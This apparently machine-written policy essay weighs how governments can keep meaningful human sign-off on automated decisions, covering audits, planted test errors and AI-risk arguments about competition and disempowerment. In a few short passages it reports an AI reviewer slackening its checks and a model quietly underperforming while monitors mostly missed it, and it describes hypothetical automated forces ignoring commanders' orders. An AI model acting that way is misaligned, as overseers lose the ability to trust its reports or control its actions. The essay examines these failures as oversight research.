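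A rule can exempt the busiest offices. Germany's ban on automating discretion does not apply to tax assessments or most social benefits, which have their own procedural codes. Those codes allow a fully automated decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and the authority largely decides what counts as a reason. California's Act does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law keeps states from regulating them. These plans cover roughly two thirds of Americans with insurance through work.

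Lawmakers sometimes postpone a rule until it matters less. Finland gave systems already in use 18 months to comply with some of its new safeguards, including the ban on automated reviews, because agencies needed time to change their software. The EU's AI Act was originally due to require public bodies that use AI to help decide who receives benefits to assign competent people to oversee it from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this requirement until as late as December 2027. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which gives people a chance to appeal some AI decisions to a human, was due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June.

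A delay of a year or two in requiring human decisions can have a lasting effect if agencies use the time to install AI systems and lay off reviewers. Once the rule applies, complying means hiring reviewers again, and an agency can truthfully tell legislators that this would be expensive.

### Who defends the rules

Courts have sometimes required human review where the legislature had not. Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, and it sent some of them to distant provinces for reasons nobody could explain. When teachers sued, Italy's highest administrative court held in 2019 that a person must be able to check an algorithm's decision and confirm or overturn it. Such rulings depend on somebody having the money and determination to sue, and the teachers had a strong reason to because they faced losing their homes or their jobs.

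Ombudsmen can act for people who would never go to court. In 2019, Finland's deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax administration was making automated decisions without a proper basis in law. This led to the 2023 law, which legalized automated decisions and added safeguards. Australia's ombudsman has so far had less success over the aged-care tool, because ombudsmen can only recommend changes, not order them.

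Professional associations and unions defend human decisions partly to protect their members. The California Medical Association sponsored the Physicians Make Decisions Act. California unions backed a bill that would have required human review when employers used software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. A union's interests overlap only partly with the public's. For example, an agreement that forbids layoffs keeps officials employed without giving them time to read the cases they sign off on.

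Austria's National Council passed a bill on AI in administrative procedures despite objections from many defenders of human sign-off. The bar association, ÖRAK, objected that the draft made only "the authority" responsible and said final responsibility should lie with a person, as did the digital-rights group epicenter.works (2026). Two opposition parties, the right-wing FPÖ and the Greens, voted against the bill. FPÖ (2026) called it too vague and possibly unconstitutional. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that a Green member complained that authorities, not parliament, would decide where to automate.

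Most of these critics did not oppose automation as such. In committee, the opposition did not reject the bill in principle, according to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026). *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*, an open letter from epicenter.works, accepted fully automated decisions in narrow, low-risk, rule-based mass procedures, but objected that the bill treated language models too much like ordinary programs. The business chamber, WKÖ (2026), wanted the bill in order to speed up procedures and reduce bureaucracy. Government members presented it as a modest change. One promised that no decision would simply be left to an AI, although the bill allows decisions that no person has approved.

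The vote only partly fits the argument's fifth premise, that no counterforce is strong enough. The critics could not save the general requirement of approval, but anyone who objects still gets a human decision, which Robodebt's victims could not count on.

### Do people want a human to decide?

Voters would be the strongest defenders of human sign-off if they cared enough about it. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 Americans, 71 percent opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision and 7 percent were in favour. But hiring is a personal judgment, and people may feel differently about a routine permit.

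Lee (2018), in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, asked people about decisions at work made by either a manager or an algorithm. For mechanical tasks such as scheduling, participants found the two about equally fair. For hiring and evaluating staff, they trusted the algorithm less and thought it less fair. This distinction is close to the one German law makes between rule-bound and discretionary decisions, and it suggests that the public would accept a good deal of automation in rule-bound decisions.

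Other studies found support for machines even in serious decisions. *In AI We Trust?* (Araujo et al., 2020) surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands about decisions in health, justice and the media. Respondents worried about AI in general, but for specific high-impact decisions they often rated it as good as or better than a human expert. People may also prefer a machine when they distrust the official. Miller and Keiser (2021) found that Black Americans viewed automated traffic enforcement more favourably when the police force they read about had few Black officers.

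People may value human deciders partly for the chance to be heard. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked about 6,000 Americans to judge the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the human judge fairer on average, but a hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap. They rated an AI judge that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. An official who signs a draft without reading it also offers neither, so nominal approval may have little public support once people know what it involves.

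Respondents in these studies answered questions about imaginary cases and did not have to wait longer or pay more tax for a human decision. Most of the studies also predate the current systems. Austria may soon provide better evidence, because anyone there who receives an automated decision can replace it with a human one by sending a short letter. If many people object even to decisions in their favour, they must care about who decides, but if only those who were refused object, they probably just want a different answer.

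## Keeping human approval for fewer decisions

An agency that cannot give every decision ten minutes of an official's time can give up sign-off on most decisions so that officials have time to examine the rest before approving them. In the earlier example, 139 reviewers who receive a million cases a month have one minute for each. If nine in ten cases take effect without sign-off, the same reviewers have ten minutes for each of the other 100,000.

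### Sorting by stakes, reversibility and discretion

To choose which decisions should still need human approval, an agency can ask how much harm a mistake would do, how hard it would be to undo, and how much discretion the law gives the official. An order taking a child into care scores high on all three, and a parking permit scores low. Many decisions score high on some and low on others. Calculating a pension from a fixed table involves no discretion, but an error can leave someone poor for years. A council has wide discretion over a grant to a village festival, though a mistake would do little harm.

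If catching errors were its only purpose, review would be worthwhile only where a mistake does more lasting harm than it costs to find and correct one through review. In the earlier example, that cost was $1,000 when one draft in 100 was wrong and reviewers caught every error. If the system improves until one draft in 1,000 is wrong, the cost rises to $10,000. More accurate systems therefore justify reviewing fewer decisions, although this calculation leaves out the value of an official's judgment in discretionary cases and of the chance to refuse an unlawful order.

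The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal decisions into four levels by impact and reversibility, from brief and reversible effects to permanent ones. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The levels do not depend on whether a decision involves discretion, so a Canadian department could automate some low-impact decisions that German law reserves for officials.

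An agency could instead let the system flag the cases it is unsure about, but systems differ in how well they do this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's. An agency with 100,000 cases a month would have to review 9,600 more of them with the first system than with the second.

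Exception review, in which people check only flagged cases, misses wrong answers that are never flagged. It works worst for unusual applicants, who most need a person to look at their case. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automatic checks on a model that turns questions into database queries. The checks held back 43.7 percent of the model's wrong answers and let the rest through. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), warns that even a system that detects its own uncertainty may carry on unless its designers gave it a way to hand over the case.

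### Machines may grant, but only a person may refuse

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, lets its tools approve all or part of an application, but not refuse one or recommend refusal. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes how this works for visitor records, which let people extend a visit. A tool approves the eligibility of the most routine applicants and sends the others to an officer, who approves most of them too. An officer then does the security and criminal checks on everyone, makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's finding. For some other applications, software handles the entire approval, using rules that officers wrote.

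EU law has a similar rule for ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa. Under *Creation of the application file and examination of the application*, a chapter of the ETIAS regulation, the system issues the authorisation automatically if its checks find no match. If they find one, people verify the application and, where necessary, decide on it.

Requiring human approval only for denials saves a lot of work when most applications succeed. If software grants 70,000 of 100,000 applications, 42 reviewers can spend ten minutes on each of the remaining 30,000. Those are also the cases where a mistake is most likely to hurt the applicant. Under California's law on medical claims, insurers may likewise approve treatment by machine but need a doctor to deny it.

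Without such a rule, an organisation may do the opposite. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring processes in which a manager considers the successful candidate's profile but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. The employer wants to be sure about the person it will hire and has little reason to study the others.

Mistaken approvals can also do harm. Planning permission can take away a neighbour's light, and many of the pandemic loans that the US Small Business Administration approved in batches went to fraudsters. The asymmetric rule suits decisions where a mistaken approval costs the government no more than it can tolerate and hurts nobody else.

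It can also make officers more suspicious of the applications they receive. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants deserve approval and the software grants 60. Officers review the other 40, of whom 20 deserve refusal. Their refusal rate rises from one in five to one in two, so they may start to treat an honest but unusual file as a probable refusal.

IRCC has taken precautions against this. It teaches officers that a tool's failure to approve an application is no reason to refuse it, according to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that officers do not see the rules or the system's analysis of the visa applications it sorts. But an officer who has to assess someone's eligibility can probably guess that the software did not approve it.

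Lawyers doubt that the officer's decision is as independent as IRCC suggests. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* quotes Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, who cites internal figures suggesting officers spend under two minutes on each temporary-resident application. She argues that officers look for reasons to refuse a file after a system marks it as high-risk. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, says applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software classified them. The two-minute figure is second-hand, but if it is right, a rule that only people may refuse applications does not guarantee that officers examine them carefully before deciding.

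A government can also leave an application unanswered, which does not count as a refusal. Das and colleagues compared IRCC's assessment of its visa system with posts on Reddit. IRCC rated the impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system only approves. Applicants described delays that disrupted job offers, weddings and family visits, and one said the estimated wait had risen from about 210 days to over 390. The posts are not a representative sample and do not show that the software caused the delays. Still, an agency that adopts the asymmetric rule should set a deadline for the cases it sends to an officer and hire enough officers to meet it.

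### What a sample of 300 decisions can find

For decisions that take effect without an official, the agency has to rely on after-the-fact audits. Suppose officials recheck 300 of its 100,000 monthly decisions, chosen at random, which takes them 50 hours. If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, then

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)³⁰⁰

If 1 percent of the decisions are wrong, the chance is 95 percent. If only 20 decisions are wrong, it is about 6 percent. Larger samples help, but they quickly become expensive:

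| Files checked | Hours | Chance if 1,000 decisions are wrong | Chance if 20 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | 95% | 6% |
| 3,000 | 500 | Over 99% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 1,667 | Over 99% | 88% |
| 14,000 | 2,333 | Over 99% | 95% |

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10 percent as an example sampling rate. Reading 10 percent of files in full would take 14 reviewers, a tenth of the staff needed to approve every case, and would still miss all 20 errors in about one month in eight.

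These figures assume that the auditors recognise every error they see. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks. If auditors recognise only half the errors, the 95 percent chance falls to 78 percent.

Finding one error also does not correct the others. When 1,000 decisions are wrong, a sample of 300 contains about three of them. If all three come from the same misread rule, the agency can search for every case where the system applied that rule, but a rare error may have no such pattern.

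How much a missed error matters depends on the decision. Twenty wrong parking permits a month are tolerable, and if the fault persists, monthly samples of 300 have about an even chance of finding at least one within a year. But if the 20 errors are children wrongly taken from their parents, a year is far too long. A person needs to examine and approve such decisions beforehand, even if the system is almost always right.

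Random sampling is also weak against deliberate targeting. If somebody alters the system so that it refuses 20 journalists, a sample of 300 will probably include none of them. An auditor who suspected this could check all the refusals in a small group. If there were 400, reading the files would take 67 hours and could reveal all 20, but the auditor would have to know which group to check.

Samples should include cases that nobody is likely to complain about. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment-insurance system describes random manual checks of claims for which the system predicts no change in benefits. If that prediction is wrong, a claimant who should have received more would rarely find out.

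### Planting errors to test reviewers

An agency also needs to know whether officials examine the decisions they still approve. Airports test their security screeners by inserting images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags. When screeners see something suspicious, they press a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was a test image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The scores predicted how well screeners detected real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through. But a reasonably reliable score required about 100 tests per person, and the tests had to be hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

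The airport planted items in 2.9 percent of images. At that rate, an official who reviews 720 cases a month would receive 21 planted ones, spend three and a half hours on them, and take almost five months to complete 100. Buser and colleagues recommend more reliable scores when the results have consequences for the person tested. By their formula, reaching the level they consider ideal would take nearly four times as many tests, or about a year and a half. But an agency with 139 reviewers would collect 2,900 results a month, so it could learn much sooner whether its review as a whole works.

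Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert when real ones are rare. Planting 21 cases a month gives reviewers one to find almost every working day.

High scores on planted errors can mislead, because real errors may be harder to find. In the study of database queries, the simplest automatic checks stopped every planted error of the kind they were designed for, and checks by an AI judge stopped 70 to 90 percent, compared with 43.7 percent of the model's real mistakes. People miss planted errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of them overall, but only 29 percent of the smallest.

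The agency should plant subtle errors as well as obvious ones, and should also score reviewers on correct drafts. Otherwise, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a reviewer who rejected everything would appear perfect. The planted cases should concern fictitious applicants, so that a missed error harms no one.

### Limits on caseloads

Reviewers may need more time if the tests show that they are not looking. The EDPS checklist suggests a maximum workload for each shift, breaks for people who make high-stakes decisions, and independent review by more than one person when a decision has legal effects. The EU already limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of image inspection at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although researchers know little about how performance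 changes over that period.

An official can easily evade a minimum time per file by opening the file and doing something else until the time is up. A limit on the number of cases works better. If the software accepts only 720 signatures per official each month, the remaining cases form a visible queue. A minister who dislikes the queue has to hire reviewers, simplify the rules or openly remove some decisions from review.

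Reviewers need both enough time and managers who do not punish them for disagreeing with the system. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different help. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS report found that they had too many cases and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The checklist therefore recommends letting reviewers stop the whole system when they suspect a fault, without risk of reprisal.

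### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges sometimes halt trading to give people time to think. US share prices fell by more than a fifth on one day in October 1987, and exchanges later introduced automatic pauses called circuit breakers. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. A 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. The 7 percent pause took effect four times in March 2020.

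An agency could use a circuit breaker for penalties and refusals. If it issued more than twice the usual number in a week, new ones would not take effect until officials had examined a sample. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which aimed to carry out a year's usual number of interventions every week, would have triggered the breaker almost immediately. But the government wanted the increase and would probably have switched the breaker off, so someone outside the agency should control it.

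Circuit breakers can also backfire. China introduced one for its stock market in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, amid concern that investors were rushing to sell before the breaker halted trading. An agency that knew the limit that triggers a pause could issue penalties just below it, and a slow rise in errors might never reach it.

Stopping stock trading for 15 minutes does most investors little harm, but holding back a benefit for a week can leave someone unable to pay the rent. Circuit breakers are therefore better suited to debt notices than to payments. Gan and Gan note that where an agency can safely postpone decisions, it may also need fewer skilled reviewers in reserve for when its automatic checks fail.

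### AI that helps the reviewer

Reviewers could use their own AI tools, for example to search the file or compare a draft with the rules. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasises that the result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone when the person was better, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were in decision tasks, and the studies from 2022–23, taken separately, showed no overall gain or loss, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes.

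Newer experiments with generative AI give a similar average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the division may not be the cause.

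A government could cite these findings as a reason to remove the reviewer, because in decision tasks AI alone clearly outperformed people alone. But only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of AI alone, and results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to what would happen in a particular benefits office. The experiments also measured only task performance, and sign-off also has other purposes.

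The losses occur partly because people follow wrong advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI misread the mammogram. Canadian immigration officers may not use generative AI to decide applications. Even so, according to New Canadian Media, the Toronto Star reported that Canada's immigration department (IRCC) refused a permanent-residence applicant after an AI-assisted review that contained made-up details of her job.

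People and AI can do better together when they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because their errors partly cancelled out. An official who edits a machine's draft does not give an independent opinion. To give one, officials would have to decide before seeing the draft and send disagreements to a colleague. That is too slow for a million cases, but an agency could do it for a small number of serious ones.

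An agency also cannot simply hand the checking to another AI. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked a set of financial briefs, 30 percent of which were wrong. When told that the error rate was only 3 percent, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done some work less well without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

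A good automatic checker may also erode the skills of the staff who back it up. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation that chooses how much practice to give its staff. With a better checker, the organisation caught 99.3 percent of errors, compared with 86.8 percent with a poorer one, but it stopped routine practice. When the better checker failed, staff initially caught 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent in the organisation with the poorer checker. These figures come from a model, but there is some related evidence from medicine. After clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found them in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the decline.

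Sorting can make this problem worse by leaving officials only the hardest cases to learn from. American nuclear operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An agency could similarly require its reviewers to decide some ordinary cases from the file without help. If it chose those cases at random, their decisions would also serve as its audit.

### Can the threshold keep moving?

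Critics could call this an erosion of human sign-off, because sorting takes most decisions to step 4 or 5 of the six steps and the agency can move the threshold again next year. In 2018, Canada began sorting visitor-visa applications from China and India and approving the eligibility of some applicants automatically. It extended this to all other countries in 2022 and to all spouses and partners by 2024. In November 2025 it added study-permit extensions, according to Immigration News Canada. Yet none of these systems may refuse anyone, and that rule has stayed in place through eight years of expansion.

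That rule may not be very secure. Canada's immigration statute lets automated systems make decisions, and IRCC describes approval-only automation as its own approach, so a later minister might be able to abandon it without a new law. The Treasury Board's directive is also government policy, and the board reviews it every two years. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, lists seven immigration systems. All are rated at level II, the highest level that does not require a human decision. Their limited powers may justify that rating, but the department fills in the questionnaire that produces it, and only nine of the 65 questions about risk ask for a written explanation. The Emirati decree-law requires proportionate oversight but likewise leaves agencies to classify their own risks.

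Some changes to the threshold for human approval are justified, because a more accurate system needs less review. To prevent unjustified changes, a legislature could list the decisions that always need approval from an official who has examined the case, and let an agency shorten the list only after an outside body has tested the system on a blind sample of cases. A high rate of agreement between officials and the system would not be enough to justify shortening the list. The agency could also publish an annual figure for the share of decisions that a person approved, so that a gradual decline would be visible.

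Supporters of sorting can reply that little is lost, because approval of every case was already nominal. This is convincing for an agency whose officials have one minute per file, but only if the agency keeps those officials. If only 100,000 of a million cases still need human approval and the finance ministry responds by cutting the 139 reviewers to 14, each case gets one minute again. The law therefore needs to protect the time per case as well as the list of decisions that require approval.

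Even with enough reviewers, the government can carry out nine decisions in ten without involving anyone who might object. The asymmetric rule, which automates only approvals, limits this danger because the government still needs officials to stop benefits, impose fines and refuse visas. But it could still favour its supporters by granting their applications at once and leaving everyone else's in the queue.

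## Whether any government could hold out in the long run

Over fifty or a hundred years, a country changes governments many times, and any new minister short of money or time could drop a rule like Canada's ban on automated visa refusals. Several writers on AI risk describe pressures that could eventually end human approval everywhere, even where the law now requires it.

### Why resistance might fail

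The case against lasting resistance has four premises:

1. Human review has a lasting cost, because a person needs time to read a case however good the machines become.
2. That cost reduces a country's growth or weakens its security.
3. Governments that do without review therefore gain ground.
4. Governments that lose ground either copy the leaders or decline.

If all four hold, sign-off disappears even if most people in every country would rather keep it.

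Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues for the first premise. He distinguishes a "tool AI", which only gives a person information or advice to act on, as a route planner does, from an "agent AI", which acts by itself. Requiring sign-off keeps a government's AI a tool, at least for the final decision. Branwen thinks this arrangement is unstable, partly because people are slow. By Amdahl's law, the gain from removing the person grows as the AI improves, until an organisation may prefer an AI that is faster but worse in other ways.

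Agents may also become more capable than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and learn from the results of their actions. An agent can work as a tool by taking no action, so in principle it can always do at least as well as one.

Branwen uses chess to show how a human role can shrink. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players picked from moves suggested by several programs. By about 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, even slips of the mouse. People now mostly prepare opening moves for the programs.

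In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes a scenario in which countries that resist "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily", while the others appear to prosper. He expects AI to be much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure than the goals people actually have. For example, a police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them, and a system that optimises the figure may do the second if it is easier.

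Christiano also describes leaders who keep their authority in name only. A military commander might give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. Human approval could therefore become a formality for an entire state, as it can for an official with too many files. But these scenarios assume that developers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want.

### States that no longer need their citizens

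In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why governments might also lose interest in resisting. People influence the state openly by voting, but they also have influence because it needs them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. A ruler who ruins the workforce loses revenue, and one who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs the soldiers to obey. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence gave governments a reason to educate people and extend political rights.

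AI could remove much of a government's dependence on its people. If machines produce most of a country's output, the government can live on taxes from AI companies. It can also use surveillance and autonomous weapons in place of police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. Rulers may also like AI systems for administration, because systems that stay under control do not take bribes, build up power of their own or object on grounds of conscience. An official who can refuse to sign off would then be one of the last people whose cooperation the government needs.

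Paying everyone an income from AI profits might not restore the balance. It would protect people from poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. A person whose whole income comes from a government programme is also in a weak position to protest when software cuts off the payments.

Their main evidence comes from "rentier states", which are funded largely by oil or similar revenue and can give their citizens less attention. This evidence is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over revenue that foreign companies had kept. Norway was already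 a democracy when it found oil, and remained one.

Oil states may also be a poor guide to AI states, because oil states still need people to run ministries and guard palaces, and a government with capable AI might need far fewer. But democracies pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, largely because those people vote. So voting can protect people whose work the state does not need, at least while most other citizens still work.

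Voters have the best chance of protecting human sign-off while the government still depends on them for revenue and staff.

### Can a rich country afford reviewers?

Review made up 95 percent of the cost of a case in the earlier example, but the total budget was small. Suppose a country of 50 million people has officials review two decisions a year for each resident. At ten minutes and $10 a decision, this takes about 11,600 reviewers and costs $1 billion a year. If the country produces $50,000 per person, that is 0.04 percent of its output. The share would not grow even if reviewers' pay rose as fast as national income.

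The first premise is therefore true but weaker than it sounds. The cost of keeping human sign-off may last without growing, and a country may be able to afford it even if its finance ministry would like to save the money.

But the calculation depends on the number of decisions. If AI-written applications and cases opened by machines raised that number a hundredfold, review would require 1.16 million officials and cost 4 percent of output, more than most countries spend on defence. No country would pay that to have people read routine correspondence. A government facing that cost would have to sort its decisions, as the previous section described, or limit how many cases its own agencies open.

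The chess example applies best to decisions that have a correct answer. When a formula sets a benefit, a human reviewer may eventually cause more errors than they catch, as human players did in chess. But chess players agree on what counts as winning and learn the result within hours. Officials deciding whether a house extension would dominate the street have no such measure, so it is harder to show that their judgment makes the outcome worse.

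An agent that needs human sign-off also keeps most of its advantage in learning. It can still choose which documents to search for and learn from what happens after the official approves its decision. Branwen concedes that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to remain.

### Does sign-off hold back growth?

A small cost can put a country far behind if it slows growth. Suppose two countries are equally rich and one spends 1 percent of its output on human review. If both grow at the same rate, the country with review is still 1 percent behind after 50 years. If review instead cuts that country's growth from 5 to 4 percent a year, the country ends up 38 percent behind.

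The economic model in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) can help us think about which case applies. It describes a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it.

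The model predicts that the economy will eventually automate all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. If people alone did one bottleneck task, machines would produce more and more of everything else while that task stayed fixed and held the whole economy back. The gain from automating it would keep rising until it exceeded any fixed cost of doing so. In the long run, output in the model is

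Y = A(Q + H) + N

Here Q is the economy's computing power, and A converts it into output. H is the work people do alongside machines, measured by the computing power it saves, and N is the value of work that only people do. Computing power grows without limit but the human contributions do not, so people's share of income falls towards zero. People can still do the work counted in N, because it does not limit the growth of computing power.

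Human sign-off could be bottleneck work or supplementary work. Restrepo lists decision making and national security as possible bottlenecks and judicial work as possibly supplementary, but calls these examples illustrative. A reasonable test is whether the number of approvals grows with the population or with the economy. Decisions about children in care and house extensions should grow mainly with the population. Permits for power stations, factories and data centres could grow with the economy, as could approvals of dealings between firms run by AI. If output and these approvals both rose a hundredfold, and each approval still took as long to read, the country would need a hundred times as many reviewers or would have to grow more slowly.

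A government could ease the conflict by having officials approve larger plans, such as how many power stations a region may have and where they may go, while software checks each design. Officials would then no longer sign off on individual permits. Human sign-off would be easier to keep for decisions about people's lives, because reviewing them does not delay much else.

Restrepo's model leaves out voters, rival states and mistakes. It also assumes that enough computing power can make up for any missing human quality, such as a therapist's empathy. Human approval may be an exception, because part of its purpose is to make the government get a person's consent, which a better machine cannot supply. A country could keep that protection for supplementary work and go on growing, but for bottleneck work it would have to choose between the protection and growth.

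### How quickly could other states gain ground?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did. AI may gain new abilities quickly, but organisations have to rearrange their work before they benefit, and regulation slows adoption where mistakes are dangerous. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. On this view, a state that drops review early gains no lead over others, because the errors come long before the benefits.

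Careless competitors can also lose out. California suspended the robotaxi firm Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise a year later. Waymo, a more cautious rival, kept operating.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that their forecast is conditional. In November 2025 they wrote a joint essay with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, but that strong AGI would not be one if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems.

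That condition became more pressing in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI unveiled capabilities so dramatic that its leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke openly of the arrival of AGI. If they are right, the period in which the "normal technology" forecast applies may already be ending.

Government adoption in 2026 partly fits the forecast. England's planning tool and Nevada's appeals tool, for example, still leave the decision to an official. Bullock and colleagues attribute such delays partly to old computer systems, a shortage of skilled staff and public distrust. The Emirates and Austria are moving faster.

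Slow adoption delays the loss of sign-off but does not prevent it. At the Dutch student-grants department, the officials' approval disappeared over about twenty years.

AI companies offer a faster example. Anthropic once promised to pause development of potentially dangerous models. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that it would not pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). The company still showed some restraint in November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Even so, a promise to pause is much weaker when it depends on what rivals do.

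Governments face weaker competition than these companies do, because few people can move to another country as easily as a customer can switch AI models, which takes minutes. Governments can also restrain the companies. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concludes that the United States is now both able and willing to stop an advanced AI model from spreading, though it has not settled who should decide or on what evidence. A state that can block a valuable product from its most successful companies can presumably also require officials in its own agencies to keep reading the files.

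### Copy the leaders or decline?

Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, asks when competition leaves people any choice. In an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming may be an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

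Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future, meaning one decided by competition. A world government could ban practices that give an unwanted advantage, states could agree to ban them and enforce the agreement, or defence could become so much easier than attack that a state could ignore what its rivals did. If competition is certain to decide the future when all three conditions are absent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are absent. For example, if a world government has a 30 percent chance, strong coordination has a 40 percent chance without a world government, and strong defence has a 40 percent chance without either, then the chance that all three are absent is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate.

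States have kept uncompetitive practices for a long time without any world government. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules could make those countries more competitive. People today live far above subsistence, so a country can survive some inefficiency. Technology also changes so fast that states with the best institutions for one period have no time to displace the others before the next begins.

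A government's freedom to tolerate waste may not last. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi suggests that economic growth must slow eventually because the laws of nature limit how efficiently anyone can grow food or run a computer. If population then kept growing, perhaps because digital minds are so easy to copy, incomes could fall back towards subsistence and waste would become dangerous again. This is a serious reason to doubt that any uncompetitive practice can last forever, but it has little bearing on what a government can do in the next fifty years.

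Falling behind is also less deadly for states now than it was for hunter-gatherers. Fazal (2007) found in *State Death* that conquest has eliminated very few countries since 1945. A country with nuclear weapons, or an ally that has them, can grow more slowly than a rival without being invaded. AI could weaken that protection, for example by making nuclear-armed submarines easier to find. The pressure to copy a faster rival would then be much stronger, mainly in defence but also in the ministries that supply it.

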